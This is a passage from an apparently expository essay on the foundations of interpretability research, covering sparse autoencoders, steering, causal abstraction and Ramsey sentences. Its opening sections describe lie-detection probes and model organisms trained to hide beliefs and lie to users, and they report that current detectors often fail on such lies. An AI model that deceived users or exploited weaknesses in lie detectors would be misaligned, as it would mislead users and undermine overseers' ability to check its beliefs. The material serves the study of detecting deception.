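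Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern with truth. They trained probes on five types of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on *sycophantic* lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's beliefs. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. This shows that one formula can cover every kind of case in the study, but not that it would cover a new kind.

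The probes also failed on an "expectation-inverted" dataset, though it is less clear there that the label was at fault. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person who makes statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count a true statement in this setting as a lie, because the user expects false ones. Many people would instead call a false statement part of the pretense and a true one a mistake. Whether the probe misclassifies these cases depends on how one extends the word "lie" to them, and we can't determine that from the activations.

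Cooney and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the test data. To study lies that a model learns in training, researchers build *model organisms* by training models to have some hidden behaviour. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the response as a reflex without any belief about the sky. In seven families of existing model organisms, Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If the test labels are wrong, neither a high score nor a low one shows much about the probe.

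They therefore trained 13 new model organisms that state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. One of them assumes that the user is female. When asked for a French translation, it uses feminine forms such as "allée" and refers to the user's gender in its reasoning, but when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. On these models, two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) of 0.50 to 0.65. The same methods had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied because a prompt told them to. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

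To show that a model is lying, a researcher must first establish what it believes, which already requires a kind of lie detector. More data won't remove this circularity. As Cooney and colleagues point out, it limits the tests to lies that are detectable in at least some setting. In Carnap's terms, written reasoning provides one condition for applying "believes" and the probe provides another, and it is a factual claim that the two agree. Where a model leaves no readable reasoning, "believes" has no agreed test. A probe can still be useful there, for example as one of several warning signs, but Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

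### Features, concepts and the meanings of words

Even a feature that tracks its label perfectly may not stand for the concept the label expresses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the "sycophancy" feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. Likewise, a feature that is on whenever a model is sycophantic may reflect a disposition of the model rather than a concept the model is using. Chalmers therefore prefers the neutral word "feature". Some features may correspond to concepts such as Rwanda, others to properties of the model itself, and perhaps some to whole propositions.

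The distinction affects what we can conclude from a "deception" label. The feature might be on when a text is about deception, when the model is deceiving someone, or when the model has deception as a goal. Training texts can make these hard to tell apart, because stories about liars contain both the topic and the behaviour. Chalmers also argues that lists of active concepts leave out how the concepts combine. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both on, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we knew which proposition it was representing, we would still need to know whether the model believed it, wanted it to be true, or was merely considering it. Probes can sometimes decode whole propositions, such as whether a black piece is on a particular square in the board game Othello. But training a probe requires knowing the right answers,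 which is easy for a board game and much harder for a model's goals.

Grindrod asks whether we can learn anything about word meaning in general from features. According to *holism* about meaning, words mean what they do at least partly because of their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. If holism is right, a feature that matches the word "coffee" should be related to other features roughly as the word is related to "espresso", "tea" and "café", which no test of a single feature would show.

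SAEs suggest a different picture, in which the meaning of "king" is made up of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", and a list of features might serve as a word's definition. One argument for this view is that an SAE rebuilds activations by adding features together, so the features must be the parts of what the activations represent. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild the words from a common stock of strips. The strips would be parts of the printed words but not of their meanings.

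The features that SAEs produce don't look much like basic ingredients either. A random sample from Gemma 2 included features for salt, air conditioning systems and video compression standards. For "growing" in the *Moby Dick* sentence, the strongest feature was one for "grow", which leaves little for the others to add. The features of larger SAEs can be even less basic. A small SAE might have features for red, blue, green, circle and square, while a larger one has a separate feature for each of the six combinations, such as blue square, so that only one needs to be on at a time.

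Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, and that holism still holds. But a network needs separate nodes, and between any two directions in activation space there are infinitely many others. Grindrod answers that we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". This seems right, but it relies on our understanding of those words. It also doesn't settle which directions should be nodes, since SAEs of different sizes find different sets of directions.

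## The decoder: rebuilding and changing activations with features

An SAE feature's label usually describes what turns the feature on, which depends only on the encoder. Researchers who also rely on the feature's decoder direction **d**ᵢ make claims that the encoder's formula doesn't imply, such as that activations are sums of feature directions, or that adding the "coffee" direction will make a network write about coffee.

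### What exact reconstruction would imply

Suppose the feature f on the two-neuron layer, where f = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), has decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), and the baseline is also (0.5, 0.5). The decoder then computes:

**â** = (0.5, 0.5) + f · (0.5, 0.5)

Input A has activations (0.9, 0.8), so f is 0.7. The decoder adds (0.35, 0.35) to the baseline and returns (0.85, 0.85). The reconstruction error is (0.9, 0.8) − (0.85, 0.85) = (0.05, −0.05).

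The formula defines **â** in terms of a₁ and a₂, so naming it is conservative. The equation **a** = **â** adds the claim that the decoder rebuilds every activation exactly. Since this decoder always returns two equal numbers, the equation implies that a₁ = a₂ whenever N holds. It also implies that both activations are exactly 0.5 whenever N fails, because f is then 0. The bounds on a₁ and a₂ imply neither statement, so the equation is creative. It is also false of input A, so adding it to a base theory that includes A's recorded activations produces a contradiction.

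An SAE is not expected to be exact, so a more realistic claim is that its error is small. When N holds, each rebuilt activation is the average of a₁ and a₂, so the two parts of the error are (a₁ − a₂)/2 and (a₂ − a₁)/2. "When N holds, neither part of the error is larger than 0.1" therefore translates to "when a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1, a₁ and a₂ differ by at most 0.2". This is true of input A but would be false of an input with activations (1, 0.2), so even the weaker claim does not follow from the bounds alone.

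Researchers usually report a real SAE's average accuracy as the share of the variation in activations that the rebuilt versions account for. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports shares of 77.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 86.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over all layers.

### Keeping the error or dropping it

A researcher can make the equation exact by defining the error as whatever the decoder leaves out:

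**e**(x) = **a**(x) − **â**(x)

Defining the error as **e** = **a** − **â** makes **a** = **â** + **e** a theorem. The definition is explicit, so adding it is conservative, but the equation no longer tests the features. It would still be true if the decoder direction were (−3, 7). The decoder would return (−1.6, 5.4) for input A, and the error would be (2.5, −4.6). Only a claim about the error's size or effects can count for or against a set of directions.

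Dropping the error gives a rival theory, in which input A has activations (0.85, 0.85). How much this matters depends on what the next layer computes. A neuron that depends only on a₁ + a₂ is unaffected, because the sum is 1.7 either way. A neuron that computes ReLU(a₁ − 0.6) outputs 0.3 with the real activations and 0.25 with the rebuilt ones. On input B, whose activations are (0.9, 0.1), the decoder returns (0.5, 0.5), and the output of this second neuron drops from 0.3 to 0.

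### Running a network on rebuilt activations

Researchers test the rival theory by replacing the real activations with rebuilt ones and running the rest of the network. They usually measure the change in *cross-entropy*, which is lower when the model predicts better. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this change for nine models. Substitution raised the cross-entropy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 2.884 to 2.965, and that of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia from 2.967 to 3.205. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token therefore fell by about 8% for Gemma and 21% for Pythia. A single direction can account for part of the increase in cross-entropy. Keeping the direction of greatest variation out of the SAE and restoring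 it afterwards reduced the increase by 44% for a Qwen model, but by at most 11% for the other eight models.

Another common measure is the *loss recovered*. It compares the damage from substitution with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (CE with rebuilt activations − CE normally) / (CE with zeros − CE normally)

This number can look better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports 98.3% for Llama. If zeroing a layer raised the cross-entropy from 3 to 13, a score of 98.3% would still mean an increase of 0.17, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 16%.

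The measure can exceed 100%. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a score of 1.03 for an SAE whose rebuilt activations gave better next-token predictions than the network's own. The paper acknowledges that access to the right answer might explain some of the gain, because the method uses the next token as a target when it selects layers. Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the rebuilt activations are accurate, since a perfect reconstruction would score exactly 1.

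Results on one kind of text may also not carry over to another. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs on a model that processes both images and text. Substituting rebuilt activations at the image tokens lowered accuracy on questions about images only slightly. Substituting them at every token lowered accuracy to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on image captions with simple instructions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions.

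### What the error contains

The reconstruction error is defined entirely in terms of the activations, so they determine it completely. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of the error linear functions of the activations could predict. They fitted the functions on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on 97,000 others. The functions predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. Linear functions predicted the error's squared length better, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation.

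The two-neuron layer shows how an error can be predictable. The feature f depends only on the sum of a₁ and a₂, so when N holds, all of their difference goes into the error, and a linear formula gives that error exactly. Engels and colleagues similarly infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

The part of the error that no linear function predicts may be a deeper problem for the claim that activations are sums of feature directions. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, this nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew with the number of active features held fixed. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. They conclude that the nonlinear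 part probably isn't made of features that a larger SAE would find. This conclusion is tentative because the differences are small and the more detailed tests used a single SAE.

However, the nonlinear part does affect the network's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the rebuilt activations, predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also cite Wes Gurnee's 2024 finding that substituting rebuilt activations harms predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that this gap disappears if the random changes point along the difference between two real activations. So reconstruction errors may be no worse than other realistic changes, and the network may be unusually insensitive to the directions used in the earlier comparison.

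### Error terms in circuit tracing

Researchers who trace *circuits* look for the chain of features that leads a network to a particular output. They can do this with a replacement model that computes with features instead of the original activations. Without error terms, its output may differ from the network's. If the researchers record the error on a given input and add it back as a constant, the outputs match on that input, but features then leave part of the calculation unexplained. Engels and colleagues note that circuit analysis relies on large error terms of this kind. They could predict at most about 10% of the error in one layer from the SAE outputs of the components feeding into it.

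Adding the recorded error is conservative if nothing else changes. But researchers usually want to know what would happen if a feature were off. If we set f to 0 on input A and keep the recorded error, we get (0.5, 0.5) + (0.05, −0.05), or (0.55, 0.45). This assumes the error would have been the same if f were 0. The definition of **e** doesn't imply that. On inputs B and C, where f really is 0, the errors are quite different: (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0).

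Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, treat the error in two ways. To test whether a group of features matters for a task, they remove the features and add the original error back, so that the rest of the activation stays the same. To measure the effect of one feature, they compare the rebuilt activation with and without that feature, leaving out the error both times. If they instead compared the rebuilt activation without the feature to the original activation, they would measure the combined effect of removing the feature and dropping the error.

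### Steering

*Steering* means changing a feature's contribution to the activations while the network runs, usually by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the prompt "My favorite drink is", and it continued with margaritas and mojitos. When they amplified quantity 9463, the well-behaved coffee feature, it wrote about coffee instead.

One standard method, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, take from Templeton and colleagues, sets feature i to a chosen value α, runs the decoder, and adds the original error back. The result is:

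**â** + (α − fᵢ)**d**ᵢ + **e** = **a** + (α − fᵢ)**d**ᵢ

Since **â** + **e** equals **a**, all the other features cancel out. Successful steering with this method is therefore evidence about one direction, not about whether activations are sums of feature directions.

The error doesn't cancel if a researcher leaves it out, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) does. Suppose we raise f from 0 to 0.2 on input B. If we keep the error, the activations change from (0.9, 0.1) to (1, 0.2). If we leave it out, they change to (0.6, 0.6), mostly because the error is missing.

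Whether the effects of steering are new consequences depends on the base theory. A theory about the activations that inputs produce may not cover altered activations. For example, adding 0.4 times the direction (0.5, 0.5) to input A's activations gives (1.1, 1), although no input brings a₁ above 1. But if the base vocabulary also has symbols for what later layers compute from any given activations, and the base theory includes the weights, the effects of steering follow by calculation, whether or not anyone calls the feature "coffee". If the next layer computes ReLU(a₁ − 0.6), adding 0.2 times the direction raises its value on input A from 0.3 to 0.4. On input C, a₁ rises only from 0.2 to 0.3, so the value stays at 0.

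### Do features that detect a concept also steer towards it?

The name "coffee" does add a claim if people use it both for what the encoder detects and for what the decoder direction causes. Ronge and colleagues adopt Timo Freiesleben's definition, under which part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Requiring both conditions adds no factual claim, since a feature that meets only one doesn't count as representing the concept. But labellers usually check only what turns a feature on. Someone who then expects the feature to steer towards its label is assuming that the two criteria agree, which is a factual claim, as it is with Carnap's reduction pairs.

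One general reason to expect disagreement is that the weights that detect a signal need not resemble the signal itself, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out. Suppose texts about coffee raise a₁ by 0.3 and leave a₂ alone, while unrelated variation moves both neurons up or down by the same amount. The best detector is a₁ − a₂, because the unrelated variation cancels out, so a probe would learn weights like (1, −1). But texts about coffee change the activations by (0.3, 0). Adding a multiple of (1, −1) would also lower a₂, which texts about coffee don't do.

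*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering directly, using 500 concepts from SAE labels at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. It measured detection by AUROC on labelled texts. For steering, a language model gave each output three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. *AxBench* combined these so that a low score on any of them pulled down the total.

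| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

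The probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than any other method in the table. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A single direction can both detect and steer fairly well, but in this comparison it had to be trained on both tasks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels were often shallow, which partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

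Arad and colleagues argue that most features are good at one task or the other. They apply the network's final output step directly to a feature's decoder direction to find which tokens it promotes. The feature's *input score* is the share of its most activating tokens that are among these promoted tokens. Its *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the promoted tokens. Among 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, those in early layers mostly had high input scores, those in late layers mostly had high output scores, and few had both.

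One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though "primary" had just appeared. A language model predicts the next word, so a feature that detects one word may well promote the words that follow it. Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about a girl's hair, although "hair" wasn't among the tokens that activated it most. A feature with a low input score may therefore still detect something, such as contexts in which the word it promotes is likely to come next.

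When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, SAE steering scored 0.546 on AxBench at layer 20 of the larger model. They describe this as nearly a threefold improvement on the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But their own unfiltered features scored 0.293, so filtering slightly less than doubled the score. The rest of the improvement must come from other differences between the experiments.

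Jørgensen and Hansen give the best evidence that the same feature can detect a concept and steer a model toward it. They matched SAE features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of asking a language model for labels. They kept the 50 best-matching pairs of features and tags. On several forums, these features steered about as well as the fine-tuning method LoRA had in AxBench, though worse than a prompt. The selection included a filter based on the output score of Arad and colleagues, but removing it made only a modest difference, so choosing features by what they detect was enough to find ones that also steer.

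This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing the best detectors did not help. But Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could discard all but the closest matches. Jørgensen and Hansen's result may hold only for features that fit a human category unusually well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which compared SAEs across several model sizes and designs, emphasises a gap between interpretability and usefulness for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen cite it as finding some correlation between the two.

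The answer can also depend on how strongly a researcher steers. Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" after the words "My favorite sport is". At a setting of 1, the model switched from baseball to soccer and didn't mention tennis, but at 2 it wrote about tennis. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature in a small Qwen model whose most activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "I am only an AI". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. With moderate amplification, the model often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, and with strong amplification the disclaimers disappeared.

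The change of voice in Qwen is only partly convincing because much of the amplified text was incoherent. A similar change in a Gemma model, from disclaimers to a collective "we", left the text coherent. But when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, they found no other coherent examples, partly because steering strong enough to change the voice had usually already damaged the text. A researcher testing whether a feature "steers towards disclaimers" has to specify a strength, and this feature would pass or fail depending on the strength chosen.

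Changing a feature may also have different effects in different contexts, whatever the strength of the change. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gives to possible next tokens. Removing a feature always changes the rebuilt activation along the same direction, but later layers can turn this into different changes in the output. Of the 10,632 features that were related to the countries of cities and had enough data to analyse, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed the same way. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions.

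Consistent effects were also rare among features active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, where only 3 of 239 had them. Yet such features mattered in one task, where the model had to output the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. Removing nine features together reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine similarly active features left it at about 94%. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the effects vary because the right answer varies. A feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A researcher could accurately label such a feature "copying" even though it may not promote any fixed set of words.

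## The claim that the model itself uses the feature

"The model uses f" can mean simply that changing f changes the output. In this sense, Gemma 2 was using the nine features that Hoang and colleagues removed, since it lost most of its accuracy on one task without them. Often the sentence also means that f is one of the variables the model computes with, as a program that adds up a bill computes with a running total. This doesn't follow from f's formula, because the base vocabulary can define countless functions of the activations, including a₁ · a₂ and the seventh decimal digit of a₂, and nobody thinks a network computes with all of them.

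Successful steering doesn't prove that the model itself uses the feature either. Suppose the layer after our two neurons has a single neuron that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), which is exactly f. In a second network, that layer instead has two neurons, which compute ReLU(a₁ − 0.6) and ReLU(a₂ − 0.6), and neither adds a₁ to a₂. But adding (0.1, 0.1) to the activations of input A raises f from 0.7 to 0.9 and changes the next layer in both networks.

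Philosophers of science have a similar problem with words like "electron", which stand for things that nobody observes directly. Scientists know such things by their effects, and a researcher who speaks of "the model's coffee variable" knows it in much the same way.

### Describing a variable by its role

Let M(x) mean that text x mentions coffee, and let W(x) mean that the network continues x by writing about a drink. Both are old vocabulary, because anyone can check them by reading. A researcher now introduces a new predicate U, for "the network's coffee variable is on", with this postulate:

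for every x, if M(x) then U(x), and if U(x) then W(x)

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains, Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929 that we replace each new term in a theory with "there is something that plays this role". The result is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*:

there is some property X such that, for every x, if M(x) then X(x), and if X(x) then W(x)

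A theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same consequences in the old vocabulary. The postulate implies the Ramsey sentence, since U is an example of such an X, so it also implies whatever the Ramsey sentence does. Conversely, suppose the postulate implies a statement S that doesn't mention U. The proof of S uses only the fact that U satisfies the postulate, so it works for any X that does, and the Ramsey sentence therefore implies S too.

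In this example, both imply that the network writes about a drink whenever the text mentions coffee. The Ramsey sentence implies nothing more, because if this regularity holds, M itself can serve as X. So a researcher who has observed the regularity and adds that a variable underlies it has not yet made a further prediction.

Rudolf Carnap used Ramsey's idea to separate a theory's factual content from its definitions. The *Carnap sentence* is "if the Ramsey sentence is true, then the postulate is true". It is conservative for the same reason that the convention in a reduction pair is. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, points out that the Ramsey and Carnap sentences together are equivalent to the original postulate. All the predictions are in the Ramsey sentence, and the Carnap sentence is a convention about how to use the word.

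This convention does not make U eliminable. Suppose text E is about tea. It doesn't mention coffee, but the network continues it by writing about a drink. The postulate allows U to be either true or false of E, and no fact about M and W determines which. Ramsey compared statements about theoretical things to the sentences of a story that begins "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning outside the story.

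### Lewis's definitions

Lewis defined a new theoretical term as the name of whatever uniquely plays the role that the theory describes. If nothing plays the role, the term names nothing, which is why we say there is no such thing as phlogiston. If several things play it, the term again names nothing, because choosing one would be arbitrary. Lewis allows that a theory may be slightly wrong and its terms may still name things that come close enough to fitting it.

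By this standard, U names nothing unless the texts that mention coffee are exactly the texts that the network continues with a drink. Otherwise M and W both play the role, and so does every property in between. The remedy is to describe the role in more detail. Lewis's old vocabulary contains every word that people understood before the theory, not just words for observations, so it includes "because" and "it is a law that". A researcher could therefore define the coffee variable as the quantity at layer 18 that rises on texts about coffee and whose rise causes the network to write about coffee. Adding detail makes the description less likely to fit several quantities but more likely to fit none.

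Lewis takes such definitions to support realism. If the theory is true, its terms name real things and are not beads on a "formal abacus". The definitions alone imply only logical truths in the old vocabulary, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute about whether they count as explicit definitions. The hardest requirement to meet is that only one set of things fits the theory.

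### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this is hardly any knowledge, because given enough objects, some set of relations among them has whatever structure we like. For example, any three inputs A, B and C can be put in a list, so we discover nothing by saying that some relation arranges them in a line. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains, the only thing left to learn from experience would be how many objects there are.

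The objection also applies to Ramsey sentences. If "some property" can mean any grouping of objects, however arbitrary, then the only thing a Ramsey sentence adds to the theory's implications about observations is a condition on the number of unobserved objects. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replies that the charge of triviality leaves out the central role of observation in science. Observations can refute a Ramsey sentence, but they can't show that a theory has found the real variable if an artificial one would lead to the same observations.

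Newman saw that a defender would have to separate "important" relations from "trivial" ones, and thought this much harder to justify than separating real relations from fictitious ones. According to *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, Russell and most later philosophers regarded that move as fatal, although the paper looks for a way to avoid it. Others have proposed restricting "some property" to natural kinds, such as being made of gold, and excluding arbitrary collections.

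The same problem arises for networks. "This layer contains some quantity that is 2 on input A, 1 on B and 0 on C" is true because the three inputs have different activations, so a table can assign them any values. Different prompts to a language model almost surely have different activations, so every way of assigning numbers to prompts is some function of the activations. The number of distinct activations matters here, as the number of objects did in Newman's argument. The claim that "some quantity in this layer tracks coffee" therefore gives very little information.

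### Causal abstraction

An obvious response is to require more than the right values. If the network computes with the quantity, changing the quantity should change the output as its role implies. *Causal abstraction* makes this requirement precise. It translates the states of a network into the states of a simpler algorithm and, unlike an interpretation of one theory in another, must also respect *interventions*. Setting a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

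In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe the usual test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers choose an *alignment map*, which rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of the same length without losing information, and assign some of the new numbers to each variable of the algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace the numbers for one variable with those from a second input, convert the list back into activations, and let the network finish. They then check whether its output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

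Suppose the small network answers "yes" if a₁ + a₂ exceeds 1 and "no" otherwise. Our proposed algorithm first computes whether N holds and then reports the result. The alignment map rewrites the activations as their sum s and difference d, and assigns s to N. Input B has s = 1 and d = 0.8, and input A has s = 1.7. If we put A's sum into B and keep B's difference, the activations become (1.25, 0.45), and the answer changes from "no" to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. If we had assigned a₁ to N instead, the swap would have changed nothing, because A and B have the same a₁.

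This test can reject a bad hypothesis only if the alignment map is restricted. Suppose A is an English statement, B an English question and C a French statement. A rival algorithm checks whether the text is English and whether it is a question, and answers "yes" if exactly one of these is true. It correctly answers "yes" for A and "no" for B and C. It also answers "yes" if we copy C's language into B, giving it a French question, or B's language into C, giving it an English statement.

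With an unrestricted map, we can make the outputs agree. The mixture of C's language and B's other properties doesn't occur among the three inputs, so the map may place it at any unused pair of activations. If we place it at (0.7, 0.7), the sum is 1.4 and the network outputs "yes". We can place the other five mixtures in the same way. The network then passes every test for having a variable for English, although it only compares a sum with 1.

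A linear map can't do this. Under a linear map, swapping one part between B and C produces two mixtures whose activations add up to the same total as those of B and C. The sums for B and C are 1 and 0.7, so the sums for the mixtures must total 1.7. But the algorithm requires "yes" for both mixtures, so each would need a sum above 1, for a total above 2.

### Any algorithm fits almost any network

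Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps have this problem in general. Their theorem states that any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
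- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

The theorem covers swaps of values that come from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally test. Its assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues showed that, before training, the second almost surely holds for transformers, the standard kind of language model. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.

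A theorem that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. In one task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to classify whether the lists matched in both pairs or neither, as opposed to only one. With linear maps, the variables of two proposed algorithms were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier layers. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. On an untrained version with random weights, the most flexible maps still reached over 80% accuracy.

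They also studied sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, for whether the second half of the sentence repeats the names in the same order. Nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model can't solve the task, so in these cases the map must be performing the computation attributed to the model.

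### Restricting the map or testing it on new cases

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible nonlinear maps were nearly perfect throughout. This seems to favor linear maps, although they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the case for linear maps intuitive but say they cannot justify it formally.

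There is also evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss such a variable even if the network did compute with it. But if researchers allow more flexible maps, they have no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. It resembles Newman's, with "linear" in place of "important", because someone has to explain why linear quantities are the ones that count.

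Another reply is to require that a map work on new cases. The map for the English variable was a table of three inputs and their mixtures, so it makes no prediction about a fourth input. The trained maps worked on new sentences of the same kind, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences. A map can therefore fail this requirement, but whether it does depends on how different the new cases are.

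### Whether separate SAEs find the same features

If a network has variables of its own, separate attempts to find them should agree. Researchers can test this by training several SAEs on the same activations with different *seeds*, the random numbers that set the starting weights. They usually compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They often count a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. On the two-neuron layer, a₁ alone would match the sum a₁ + a₂, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions almost never come that close.

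Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared between SAEs only if both its encoder weights and its decoder direction matched. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, shared only 30% of their features. For SAEs with about 33,000 features on a small Pythia model, the figure was 42%. Even among nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of those features had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so a feature that is easy to label may still be missing from another SAE trained on the same data.

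Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on the same Pythia model. This is compatible with the lower figures because 0.80 is the average similarity of matched features, not the share above a threshold, and they chose training settings that maximized it. Average similarity was 0.51 for the features that were on least often and 0.96 for those that were on most often.

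The largest of these studies, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The average chance that a feature would reappear in another SAE was about 0.75, but features tended towards the extremes. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable group, but it levelled off at about 8%. The type of encoder mattered too:

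| SAE type | Features on at once | Variation explained | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAEs that agreed most with one another rebuilt the activations least accurately, so no type was best at both. But when Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from features that had recurred across many runs, the new SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and about as accurate.

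The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the network's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. But they were not just noise, because the unstable features of different SAEs lay in much the same region of activation space, which had fewer dimensions than the stable features' region. The switch from a₁ and a₂ to their sum and difference is a simple case of this, as the directions differ but span the same plane. In a simulation where 20 of the true features shared two dimensions, SAEs found those two dimensions but seldom the same directions within them.

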